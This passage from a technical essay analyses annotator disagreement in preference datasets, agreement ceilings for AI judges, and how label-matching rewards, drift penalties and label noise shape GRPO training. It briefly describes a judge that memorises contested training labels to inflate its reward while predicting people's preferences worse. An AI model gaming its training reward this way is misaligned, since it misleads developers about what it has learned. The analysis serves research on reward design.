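The first dataset, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, from a pool of 189. Annotators either picked the better response and said whether it was slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. The second, HelpSteer2, has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, from a pool of roughly 1,000 people in the United States. These annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between the two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

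A pair counts as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Annotators had significant preferences in both directions on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Before any filtering, the weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

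The 39% depends partly on panel size, because a larger panel is more likely to include a dissenter. If 90% of people prefer response A, a panel of four will still disagree about 34% of the time, so the 39% is not the share of pairs on which the public is split. The differences in panel size and rating scale also make it risky to conclude that MultiPref's content is more divisive than HelpSteer2's.

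The team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset with these causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
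| Response style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity, or how much the reader should already know | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
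| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

In MultiPref, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53, and either could suit a reasonable person. In HelpSteer2, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's qualities, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

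Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than annotator error. They find that factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts play a part in over 75% of disagreements. Even their "errors" class refers to errors in the responses, not in the annotations. An annotator may overlook a false statement by mistake, or may notice it and consider it minor.

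The study gives good evidence that most diverging pairs offer a sensible reason to disagree, but weaker evidence that this reason produced the votes, because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs and did not ask the annotators. Two responses nearly always differ somewhat in length, so the researchers could attribute a disagreement to length even if an annotator had voted carelessly. The researchers' labels for the causes agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Some annotators may also have been hesitating, as people did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

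Existing judges gave little sign of which pairs were divisive. On MultiPref, an AI judge with a widely used evaluation prompt named a winner on 73.8% of diverging pairs and on 73.1% of pairs where no annotator opposed the majority's choice. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%, so the judge was slightly more cautious about diverging pairs. With standard scalar reward models, a small gap between the two responses' scores was no better than chance at detecting pairs with significant preferences on both sides.

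### How filtering raises agreement

HelpSteer3-Preference seems to contradict all this. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for its 40,476 pairs, which would mean that annotators hardly disagreed. The figure describes the ratings that remained after several steps of selection:

1. Three to five annotators rated each pair on a six-point scale: −3, −2 and −1 for the first response being much better, better or slightly better, and 1, 2 and 3 for the second. There was no tie, but annotators could mark both responses as invalid, in which case the team removed the pair.
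2. The team kept the three ratings closest to one another and discarded the rest.
3. If those three still spanned more than two points, the team dropped the pair as too subjective or poorly judged.
4. The label is the average of the three ratings, rounded to a whole number.

Such steps greatly raised measured agreement in the dataset's predecessor. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used nearly the same procedure and reports kappa at each stage. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw ratings. Keeping the three closest ratings and dropping the 10% of pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843. Removing a further 22% of pairs, whose average rating rounded to zero, raised it to 0.878.

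Selection of this kind can create agreement even when votes are random. Suppose five people vote for A or B by tossing coins. Any two of them agree half the time, and kappa is 0. But at least three of the five votes always match, so keeping only the three most similar votes gives perfect agreement on every pair and a kappa of 1.

The effect is less extreme for HelpSteer3, because its finer scale lets three people who favour the same response differ in how strongly they favour it, but it is still large. If five annotators picked among the six ratings at random, at least three would land on the same side of the scale, where ratings are never more than two points apart, so step 3 would never drop a pair with five valid ratings. The three closest ratings would have a weighted kappa of about 0.89, the same as the published figure. With only three random annotators, there would be no spare ratings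 to discard, but step 3 alone would raise kappa to about 0.83 by dropping 72% of the pairs.

HelpSteer's annotators were not rating at random, since the raw kappa in 2024 was 0.489 and few pairs failed the spread test. Wang and colleagues also credit strict recruitment and quality control for the high kappa in HelpSteer3, and these may well have raised real agreement. But that kappa of 0.890 was calculated after selection, so it can't show how much they raised it or what happened to contested pairs. For example, selection reduces ratings of −2, −2, −1, 2 and 2 to −2, −2 and −1, so the dataset records a clear win for the first response although two of the five annotators preferred the second.

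Selection also raises the agreement figure in the speech study. Asonitis and colleagues report that 76.4% of listeners agreed with the majority on clean commercial speech, but they measured this only on pairs with a clear majority. If "clear" meant at least ten votes out of fifteen, random votes would agree with the majority 70% of the time on such pairs. The 53% agreement between random halves better reflects how little the listeners agreed, because it was not limited to these pairs.

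### The highest accuracy a judge can reach

Disagreement limits the measured accuracy of any judge, even one that predicts exactly how annotators split. Suppose annotators split 70/30 on every pair of responses. Two randomly chosen annotators agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), and a judge that always picks the more popular response matches a single annotator's label 70% of the time. No judge can do better, because the prompt and responses don't indicate who will label the pair.

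This is the agreement ceiling for single votes. It rises if each label is a majority of several votes, since the popular response then wins more often. With three voters it wins if all three or exactly two choose it:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

With five voters, it needs five, four or three votes:

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.837

| Label on each pair | Best possible accuracy |
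|---|---|
| One vote | 70.0% |
| Majority of three | 78.4% |
| Majority of five | 83.7% |
| Majority of fifteen | 95.0% |

Every row describes the same population, yet a judge could not sustain 80% accuracy when scored against single votes, and 80% would be mediocre when scored against the majority of fifteen votes.

Real pairs differ in how people split on them. In general, the ceiling against single votes is the average, over all pairs, of p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. An agreement rate is not enough to calculate this, but it does set limits. If two random people agree at rate a, and ties are not allowed, the ceiling lies between

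a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The ceiling on a judge's accuracy is at its upper limit if every pair splits in the same proportion, and at its lower limit if the dataset mixes unanimous pairs with even splits. For example, with an agreement rate of 58%, the ceiling is 70% if every pair splits 70/30, but 58% if 16% of pairs are unanimous and the rest split evenly.

Human agreement is therefore a poor benchmark for a judge. The automated grader in GDPval agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as only 5% below the experts' agreement with each other. With ties excluded, the best possible grader would score between 71% and 82%, so the real shortfall could be as large as 17 points. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), annotators choosing the more persuasive of two arguments agreed with each other 56.0% of the time, while an AI judge matched their majority vote 72.0%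 of the time. The judge's figure can be higher without the judge being better than people, because a majority vote is easier to predict than one person's vote.

Qu and colleagues estimate a human ceiling of 83.9% for travel plans. They assume that each pair has a true answer, that every expert reports it with the same probability, and that wrong reports are split equally between the other two options. Under these assumptions, the 71.7% agreement rate implies that an expert reports the true answer 83.9% of the time. That is the ceiling for matching a single expert, but their labels are majority votes of three experts, and the ceiling for matching those would be about 96% under the same assumptions. It is also doubtful that each pair has a true answer, since the itineraries had already passed checks for factual and practical problems.

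### Five designers per pair

TASTE has enough votes per pair to test these ideas. Two groups of five designers judged images from four AI models on nine criteria, with 80 prompts for each criterion. The four images for each prompt form six pairs, which makes 4,320 pairs in all. Zhu and colleagues turned each designer's pairwise choices into a ranking of the four images, and the published votes come from those rankings.

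| Split among five designers | TASTE | If every pair split 70/30 | If all tossed coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 17.1% | 6.3% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 38.8% | 31.3% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 44.1% | 62.5% |

In a 4–1 split, six of the ten pairs of designers agree, and in a 3–2 split, four do. Averaging over the splits gives the 57.6% agreement in the earlier table, close to the 58% in the 70/30 example. Designers agreed most on whether an image showed the text the brief asked for, and least on colour harmony.

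Depending on the criterion, the designers' majority preferences formed a cycle on 6% to 15% of prompts, compared with about 21% for random rankings. These lower rates suggest that designers share a weak common order of preference, as Zhu and colleagues infer. Zhu and colleagues also infer that designers do not fall into opposing camps, but the rates can't rule out camps, because the majority never forms a cycle if three designers hold one ranking and two hold its exact reverse.

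Zhu and colleagues propose a ceiling of 0.741 for a model trained on these votes. They call it a leave-one-out figure, meaning the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. However, their formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so it counts each designer's own vote towards the majority. For a 3–2 pair, the formula gives 0.6. Leaving out a designer from the winning side would leave the other four tied 2–2, while leaving out one from the losing side would leave a 3–1 majority against that designer. With half credit for ties, the true leave-one-out figure for the whole dataset is about 0.60.

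Even a corrected version would not be a ceiling on agreement with the majority label. The 0.741 is the average share of designers who sided with their panel's majority. It measures how well the majority label predicts the vote of one random panel member, whereas a judge tested against majority labels has to predict the majority. If every pair split 70/30, the formula would give 0.746, but the best judge would match 83.7% of the labels. With coin tosses it would give 0.69, and no judge could do better than 0.50. (Zhu and colleagues put the coin-toss value at 0.625, which is actually the share of 3–2 splits.)

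Their second proposed ceiling, 0.767, assumes that a judge gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and guesses at random on the 3–2 pairs. But a 3–2 vote still carries some information. In the 70/30 example, the popular response wins 70% of the 3–2 votes, so a judge that always picks it would do better than chance on those pairs. The popular response also loses about 7% of the 4–1 votes, so the same judge would not get all of those pairs right.

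The three split frequencies allow a better estimate if we treat the designers as random draws from a larger population. The best possible judge would then match between 63% and 69% of single votes, and between 70% and 81% of five-vote majorities. The ranges are wide because five votes per pair don't determine how p varies across pairs. The data fit equally well if about half the pairs split evenly and the rest split roughly 79/21, or if nearly every pair splits about 67/33 and a few are unanimous. Zhu and colleagues warn that any accuracy above 0.78 probably comes from a flaw in the test, but a sound judge might reach 0.80. The small model they trained on the designers' votes scored 0.611, so the best possible judge would beat it by at least nine points.

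## What does a reward for matching the label teach in theory?

A judge that always picks the more popular response reaches the agreement ceiling. It also earns the highest label-matching reward on average, so this is the behaviour that training encourages. In the bedtime story example, a rollout that names A, the funny story, matches the label with probability p = 0.6, and a rollout that names B, the tender one, matches it with probability 1 − p = 0.4. If the judge names A in a share m of its rollouts, its expected reward is

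m·p + (1 − m)·(1 − p) = (1 − p) + m·(2p − 1)

The right-hand side is linear in m. If p is above one half, it rises with m and is highest at m = 1, so the judge with the highest average reward names A every time. A judge that copied the parents' split and named A in 60% of its rollouts would earn 0.52 on average, compared with 0.60 for one that always names A.

A judge maximizes its expected reward by always choosing A, whether 51% or 99% of the labels favor A. The size of the majority only changes how much the judge gains by switching from "always B" to "always A", which is 0.02 at 51% and 0.98 at 99%. At exactly 50%, every mixture of verdicts gives the same expected reward.

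*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training on single verdicts as mode-seeking and argues that it necessarily discards minority views. The algebra supports this claim for the verdict. The reward ignores the written reasoning, so the judge could still mention there that many parents would prefer the tender story, but the reward doesn't encourage it to do so.

Choosing the response that most people prefer does little harm if developers only need one response to show to an unknown reader. It matters more when they use the judge's verdicts to train another model. That model would get the full reward for the funny story and none for the tender one, as if all the parents agreed.

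### The same votes under log loss

Scalar reward models usually learn from the same votes through log loss, which has a different optimum. Training maximises the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. If the model gives A a probability of q, the expected score is

p·log q + (1 − p)·log(1 − q)

The slope of this expression is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. With p = 0.6, a model that gives A a probability of 0.6 scores −0.67 on average. A probability of 0.5 scores −0.69 and a probability of 0.98 scores −1.58, so overconfidence on a contested pair lowers the average score far more than an even split does.

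A judge trained by imitation to write the recorded verdicts also trains on log loss, so if 60% of the labels favor A, in theory it would name A in 60% of its rollouts. The tendency to always pick the majority verdict therefore comes from the 0/1 reward and is not an inevitable result of the labels or the written reasoning. Reinforcement learning can also teach the judge to estimate p, the probability that a label favors A, if the judge states a probability and the reward is a proper scoring rule.

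### How much the drift penalty holds the judge back

In practice, many recipes also penalise the judge for drifting away from the starting model. Let m₀ be the share of rollouts in which the starting model names A, and let β be the strength of the penalty. For the verdict alone, training then maximises

m·p + (1 − m)·(1 − p) − β·[m·log(m/m₀) + (1 − m)·log((1 − m)/(1 − m₀))]

Setting the slope to zero gives

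log(m/(1 − m)) = log(m₀/(1 − m₀)) + (2p − 1)/β

The left-hand side is the log-odds of A, the logarithm of the ratio of A verdicts to B verdicts. Training raises it by (2p − 1)/β. With p = 0.6 and β = 0.05, the increase is 0.2/0.05 = 4, so a judge that chose A half the time before training chooses it 98% of the time afterward.

| People who prefer A | A verdicts with no penalty | A verdicts with β = 0.05, from an even start | Probability of A under log loss |
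|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100% | 60% | 51% |
| 55% | 100% | 88% | 55% |
| 60% | 100% | 98% | 60% |
| 70% | 100% | 99.97% | 70% |

A penalty strong enough to preserve the 60/40 split would need a β of about 0.49. But with the same penalty, the judge would name the popular response in only 88% of its rollouts on a clear pair with a 99/1 split.

The starting model's leaning also affects the trained judge's verdicts, especially on close pairs. Suppose the starting model picks B 95% of the time. With β = 0.05, training on a pair with p = 0.6 raises the share of A verdicts from 5% to 74%. With p = 0.51, the share only rises to 7%, so the judge still nearly always picks B, the less popular response.

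GRPO raises the log-odds more than this formula predicts because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how the success rate changes from one GRPO update to the next. Adapted to votes on a pair, it makes the rise in log-odds (2p − 1)/(β·√(m(1 − m))), where m is the current share of A verdicts. The square root is at most one half, so the rise is at least twice as large. In the example, it is 8 instead of 4, which gives 99.97% A verdicts. The rise keeps growing as the judge becomes more certain.

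The penalty in real training applies to the whole rollout, including the reasoning, while the reward depends only on the verdict. So the exact optimum for a single pair multiplies the probability of every rollout that ends in A by the same factor. Good and bad arguments for A keep the same proportions as in the starting model, and only the balance between arguments for A and B changes. Real training adjusts parameters that all pairs share, so the reasoning can get better or worse, but the reward doesn't favour either.

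Theorists had already found a similar effect in chat models, which write responses rather than judge them. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) named it preference collapse and traced it to the influence of the starting model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard methods amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude. For example, suppose the reward is a Bradley–Terry score and the starting model is equally likely to write either of two responses. Training then makes the model's odds of writing the more popular one equal to the labelers' odds of preferring it, raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.05, odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, become about 3,300 to 1. The label-matching reward, without GRPO's division, gives 55 to 1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states as a theorem that with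 no penalty, the best chat model always writes the single highest-scoring response.

### Random mistakes and shared habits

So far, every label has reflected the annotator's real preference. But annotators sometimes misread responses or click the wrong button, and the classical theory of noisy labels covers such errors. In *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988), Dana Angluin and Philip Laird assumed that every example has a correct label, which random noise flips with a fixed probability ε below one half. They showed that, given enough examples, a learner can still find a good rule by picking the one that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels.

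If the reward is 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, and each label is wrong with probability ε, a correct verdict earns 1 − ε on average and a wrong one earns ε. Noise shrinks the gap from 1 to 1 − 2ε, but the correct verdict still earns more on average as long as ε is below 0.5. The number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so the judge needs about 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 as it would with noiseless labels, and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

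Random flips also preserve the ranking of judges. A judge with accuracy a against the correct labels matches the noisy ones at a rate of ε + (1 − 2ε)·a. With ε = 0.2, a judge that is 90% accurate matches 74% of the noisy labels, and one that is 80% accurate matches 68%. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that rankings are preserved for a broad family of losses used to train scalar reward models, provided the loss under one label and the loss under the opposite label always add up to the same number. The label-matching reward has this property, since any verdict earns 1 under one label and 0 under the other. Log loss doesn't, which gives the label-matching reward an advantage in this respect.

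In 2013 Natarajan and colleagues allowed the two kinds of label to have different flip rates and showed how to correct for the noise if those rates are known. El Mansouri and colleagues apply the idea to GRPO. They write ρ⁺ for the chance that a wrong answer earns the reward and ρ⁻ for the chance that a correct answer doesn't. If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, noise multiplies the average update by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ (1 − 2ε when the two rates are equal) without changing its direction. El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that the model settles at a lower accuracy than it would with clean rewards, because noise weakens the signal but not the drift penalty.

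The factor 1 − 2ε equals 2p − 1 in the bedtime story example if ε is the share of parents who prefer the tender story. A 0/1 reward treats a slip and a sincere minority vote the same way, so both have the same effect on training. If both occur, the factors multiply. With p = 0.6 and slips on 10% of labels, 58% of labels favor A and the signal falls from 0.2 to 0.16. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites concerns that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noise. The dataset has only one vote per pair, so we can't tell from it how many of those labels were slips and how many were minority opinions.

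Errors probably don't affect all pairs equally, so Im and Li also model annotators who choose the worse response more often when the two are close in quality. They prove that error on new pairs stays near zero under both this noise and uniform noise if the data are plentiful and the preferences are easy to tell apart. But as the rate of flipped labels approaches one half, accuracy falls to chance. Their analysis covers DPO and related methods over a limited number of training steps, so it applies to judges trained with GRPO only by analogy. It also assumes that annotators choose the better response more often than not.

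That assumption fails when most annotators make the same mistake. Suppose that on some pairs the short response is better on a careful reading, but 70% of annotators skim and pick the long one. The flip rate on these pairs is 0.7, so 1 − 2ε is −0.4 and the reward trains the judge to choose the long response. More data only strengthens that preference. Collecting more votes per pair makes the labels worse, since a majority of five annotators would pick the long response on 84% of these pairs, compared with 70% for a single annotator.

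A low overall error rate can hide the problem. If these pairs make up a tenth of the dataset and all other labels are correct, only 7% of labels are wrong. Random errors at that rate wouldn't change which judge earns the most reward, but when the errors come from the shared habit, the judge that earns the most reward gets every pair in that tenth wrong.

Nishimori and colleagues mention annotators who favour responses from GPT-4 over those from GPT-3 regardless of quality. Such annotators mislabel every pair in which the GPT-3 response is better, an error rate far above the proof's limit of one half. A judge that could recognise GPT-4's style would match all of their labels. Whether a habit counts as a bias depends on what the labels are supposed to measure, and researchers have to find out from data which habits real annotators have. The reward doesn't help answer either question, because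 a shared habit and a shared preference produce the same votes.

### One group of eight rollouts

GRPO turns these averages into updates one label at a time. Suppose the judge samples eight rollouts on the bedtime stories, and six name A while two name B. The label determines which rollouts earn the reward:

| | Each of the six A rollouts | Each of the two B rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage if the label is A | +0.58 | −1.73 |
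| Advantage if the label is B | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Average if 60% of labels are A | +0.12 | −0.35 |

The average push favours A, but it is only a fifth as strong as the push from a single A label, because 2p − 1 = 0.2. Each label pushes the judge at full strength towards one response or the other, so the 60% majority shows up only after many labels. If all pushes were the same size, the judge would need about 90 independent labels before their sum favoured A with 97.5% probability. For a 51/49 split, it would need about 9,600. Chance and the starting model may therefore decide which response the judge ends up choosing on very close pairs.

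In the example, dividing by the standard deviation changes the strength of the average push but not its direction, because the rewards have the same spread whichever label turns up. Six rollouts earn one value and two earn the other. With other rewards, the spread can depend on the outcome, and the division can then distort what the model learns. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability of a random yes/no outcome, with a reward based on log loss. In their simulation, GRPO drove the stated probabilities to the lowest or highest value available, and removing the division fixed this. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds that the distortion can flatten or shift the probabilities, and proves that it disappears only if the spread of rewards is the same for every outcome. The label-matching reward meets that condition, so its preference for the majority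 would remain without the division.

### One stored label per pair

The average in the last row of the table assumes that the pair gets a new vote each time it is used in training. But a training set usually stores one label per pair and reuses it on every pass through the data (epoch). If the parent who labelled the bedtime stories chose the tender one, the B row applies every time, and the pushes continue until all eight rollouts end in B.

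For that pair, the formula for the drift penalty applies with p = 0 instead of p = 0.6. The log-odds of A fall by 1/β = 20, whereas a fresh vote on each visit would have raised them by 4. More rollouts don't help either. El Mansouri and colleagues flip each rollout's reward separately, so errors within a group partly cancel out. But a minority label affects all the rewards in the group, so 64 rollouts would only give a more precise estimate of the same update.

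The votes can still average out across pairs. If a dataset contains hundreds of choices between funny and tender stories, about 60% of the labels will favour the funny one, and a judge that learns a general rule will learn to prefer it. This worked under favourable conditions in Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, which had 10,000 questions in 20 categories, with a single random answer to each question. The model saw only the category, so it couldn't memorise individual answers. Without the division by the standard deviation, it recovered the true rate in each category almost exactly.

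A language model sees the full text of every pair and can tell them apart. This makes another strategy possible, which is to memorise the label of each pair. Suppose every pair in the dataset splits 60/40:

| | Always picks the majority choice | Has memorised every label |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the training labels | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Match with a new person's vote on the same pairs | 60% | 52% |
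| Match with the majority choice | 100% | 60% |

Memorising the labels earns a much higher training reward than learning what people prefer. It does worse on new votes, because a memorised label predicts them no better than the opinion of one randomly chosen annotator. A rising training reward on contested pairs could therefore mean that the judge is getting worse at predicting people's preferences. A reward above the agreement ceiling on the training set would be a clear warning sign, since a judge can't exceed that ceiling by understanding preferences.

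Neural networks can memorise labels that follow no rule. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an image classifier trained with 10% random labels, which it could match only by memorising them. A penalty on memorisation lowered its accuracy on those images, while its accuracy on correctly labelled training images stayed high. When annotators split 50/50 on a pair, a single vote is as unpredictable from the content as a random label. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that a Llama model trained with RLVR learned wrong answers to mathematics problems nearly as fast as correct ones, and attributes this to the model's capacity to memorise. How much such labels reduce accuracy is a separate question.

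Judges may be more vulnerable to bad labels than models that solve mathematics problems. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, point out that training reinforces a wrong stored answer only if some rollout produces it. Otherwise all rollouts earn zero, and the label wastes computation without misleading the model. In mathematics, the model would never produce many of the wrong stored answers. But a judge has only two possible verdicts, so a minority label takes effect whenever at least one of the eight rollouts agrees with it.

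Yang and colleagues also trained a small model on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong labels. Its accuracy on the wrongly labelled problems at first rose along with its accuracy on the others, but later fell behind. They attribute the early gains to shared parameters, which let training on the correctly labelled problems improve the answers to the rest. If judges learn the same way, early training would teach preferences that hold across many pairs, and later passes would increasingly fit individual votes. That would be a reason to stop early or make only one pass through the data. But this is an inference from mathematics, where the correctly labelled problems all support the same kind of valid reasoning, whereas on contested preference pairs the other labels support at most the majority's taste.

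### Which pairs get the training weight?

The judge learns nothing from a pair on which all eight rollouts agree. If the judge has a 50% chance of picking A on each rollout, all eight agree less than 1% of the time. This rises to 43% of the time when the chance of picking A is 90%, and to 92% when it is 99%. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the judge's verdict varies between rollouts.

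*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges were consistent with themselves 86% of the time when sampled at a standard level of randomness. If this means that two runs on the same pair give the same verdict 86% of the time, roughly 53% to 72% of groups of eight would be unanimous, leaving fewer than half the groups to train the judge. The lower figure applies if the judge is equally consistent on every pair, and the higher one if it is certain about most pairs and picks at random on the rest.

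It would be a serious problem if these were mainly the pairs on which people disagree, because the label would then have the most influence where it is the least informative about the majority's preference. Existing evidence suggests only a weak link between how much a model's answers vary and how much people disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, sampled ten answers per item from models of 8 to 70 billion parameters and compared the spread of the answers with the spread of human votes. On HelpSteer2 preferences, the correlation ranged from about 0.00 to 0.13.

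Poor measurement may be part of the reason, since a handful of votes only roughly shows how divided people are. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the same method gave correlations of up to 0.36 on hate speech, where items also had few votes. Ni and colleagues prompted the models to predict the most likely human label and did not train them as judges, so the result may not carry over to judges partway through training.

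*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured wavering differently, using the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible verdict. On 961 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions with human votes, GPT-4o's wavering had a correlation of 0.19 to 0.27 with human disagreement. The correlation was near zero for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B when it compared the two responses directly. There was no correlation for either model on HelpSteer2-Preference, though both had severe position bias there.

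The same study also had the models score single responses on separate qualities. GPT-4o's uncertainty correlated at 0.36 with human disagreement about correctness, but hardly at all with disagreement about complexity or verbosity. This may help explain the weak results for preferences, since Zhang and colleagues found that length and detail were among the most common causes of divided votes. A judge can be certain which response is better while readers are split over how much detail they want.

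Reading the judge's own split as an estimate of p is also risky. Li and colleagues used the share of votes across 30 rollouts to predict how a varied group would split. The typical error was about 35 percentage points for one model and 43 for another. Gemini, a Google model, simulated the group by answering as different people, so the errors could differ for real annotators.

A judge may be uncertain because it lacks knowledge or because people disagree about the pair. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tested whether a judge's uncertainty reveals its mistakes, using about 3,100 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each. The judge had to predict how the annotators had split, and neither its stated confidence nor the spread of its predicted votes showed where its predictions were wrong. The cause of the uncertainty matters a lot for training. If the judge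 is unsure which of two proofs is valid, the label probably teaches it something true. If it is unsure which of two bedtime stories is better, the label reflects one parent's taste, but GRPO gives it the same weight.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that GRPO favours contested pairs at the start of training, but in theory their share of the training signal could grow later. Labels on clear pairs all push the judge in the same direction, so its rollouts soon agree and those pairs stop contributing. Labels on similar contested pairs push in opposite directions, which would keep the rollouts split and the pairs contributing until the judge memorises them. This is an inference that the studies above can't test, because they measured models at a single point rather than during label-matching training. A direct test would need many human votes per pair and a record of how the judge's rollouts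 split during training.

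## How much label noise can this kind of training tolerate?

In theory, random label errors slow training but don't change which answers it favours, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Researchers who have tested this have reached conflicting conclusions. They have worked mainly on mathematics and programming, where they can corrupt the stored answers and still measure how often the trained model is right.

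### Claims that noise hardly matters

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems whose stored answers the researchers believed were all wrong. Scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, still rose by as much as 24 points and came within 5 points of the scores from training on correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026) report these figures in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and dispute the result.

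*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) corrupted the rewards instead of the answers, inverting the reward of every rollout on a randomly chosen share of questions so that wrong answers received 1 and correct ones 0. With rewards inverted on 40% of questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 5% on MATH-500 to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. Training collapsed only at 50%. A Llama model of similar size tolerated the noise much less well.

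In a second experiment in the same paper, Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers and instead rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to". The model peaked at 70.2% before its reasoning grew too long to finish. They conclude that it had learned most of the necessary mathematics before this training began. If so, checking answers added only 5.6 points to what the phrase rewards achieved, and inverting 40% of the rewards for correctness removed 3.8 of those points. The comparison is rough because it uses peak scores, but it suggests that the noise removed most of the benefit of checking answers.

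A language model trained as a judge may already know a lot about what people like in a response, and even a poor reward might bring that knowledge out. But developers collect preference labels to teach the model what it doesn't know, and label noise may harm that learning much more than the headline scores suggest.

The model also had little chance to memorise bad rewards. The published curves cover 150 training steps with batches of 128, or at most 19,200 of the 57,000 problems, so it probably saw few problems more than once.

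### Wrong answers that were right

Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the "wrong" answers in the dataset that Shao and colleagues used, and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to match a correct answer written in a different format. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared these lists with the "wrong" answers using a program and a second model, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data and kept 12,769 problems with answers that really were wrong.

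Training on these answers gave scores 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct ones, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. When the stored answers were random numbers, the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than it had before training.

These tests used only wrong answers, an extreme case. In a separate series that varied the share of wrong answers, the loss grew from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe, though one could consider a 1.5-point loss tolerable.

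The training reward did not reveal the problem. It was about two and a half times as high on the wrong answers as on the correct ones, because the wrong answers had come from the same model, which could easily produce them again. A judge trained on labels from a closely related model could show the same misleadingly high reward.

Zhu and Kang also tested naturally occurring human errors, using BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases, each with a stored query that should retrieve the answer. They checked 600 training examples and found that 372 (62%) needed correction. One researcher corrected each example and another verified the correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

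This is closer to the situation with preference labels, since human errors tend to follow patterns. But the error rate was very high, and each model trained on the same 600 examples ten times, so it had many chances to learn individual mistakes. Unlike contested preference pairs, nearly all the examples also had a right answer that the two researchers could agree on.

### Tolerance depends on the model and the subject

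*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026) replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong answers, most combinations of model and subject scored close to the noise-free result. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong answers. Llama models deteriorated in those subjects when 50% or more of the answers were wrong, as did Qwen models on puzzles about graphs (networks of points and links).

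The paper attributes the difference to what the models had learned earlier, and tests this by training a small Llama model on data with 70% wrong answers. The model improved despite the noise when it had first been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on imitating written reasoning. Imitating the reasoning without the extra mathematical text did not help in this setting.

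These results conflict less with those of Zhu and Kang than the titles suggest. A loss of a point or two at 10% noise could also be described as "close to the noise-free result". The supposedly wrong answers in the April study came from the model too, so some of them may have been right. If 16.4% were right, as in the dataset that Shao and colleagues used, the 70% setting would contain about 59% wrong answers.

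### When does noise reverse the learning?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether noise only slows learning or also changes where it ends. Their analysis, called RLVεR, depends on a single number:

J = (chance that a correct answer is rewarded) − (chance that a wrong answer is rewarded)

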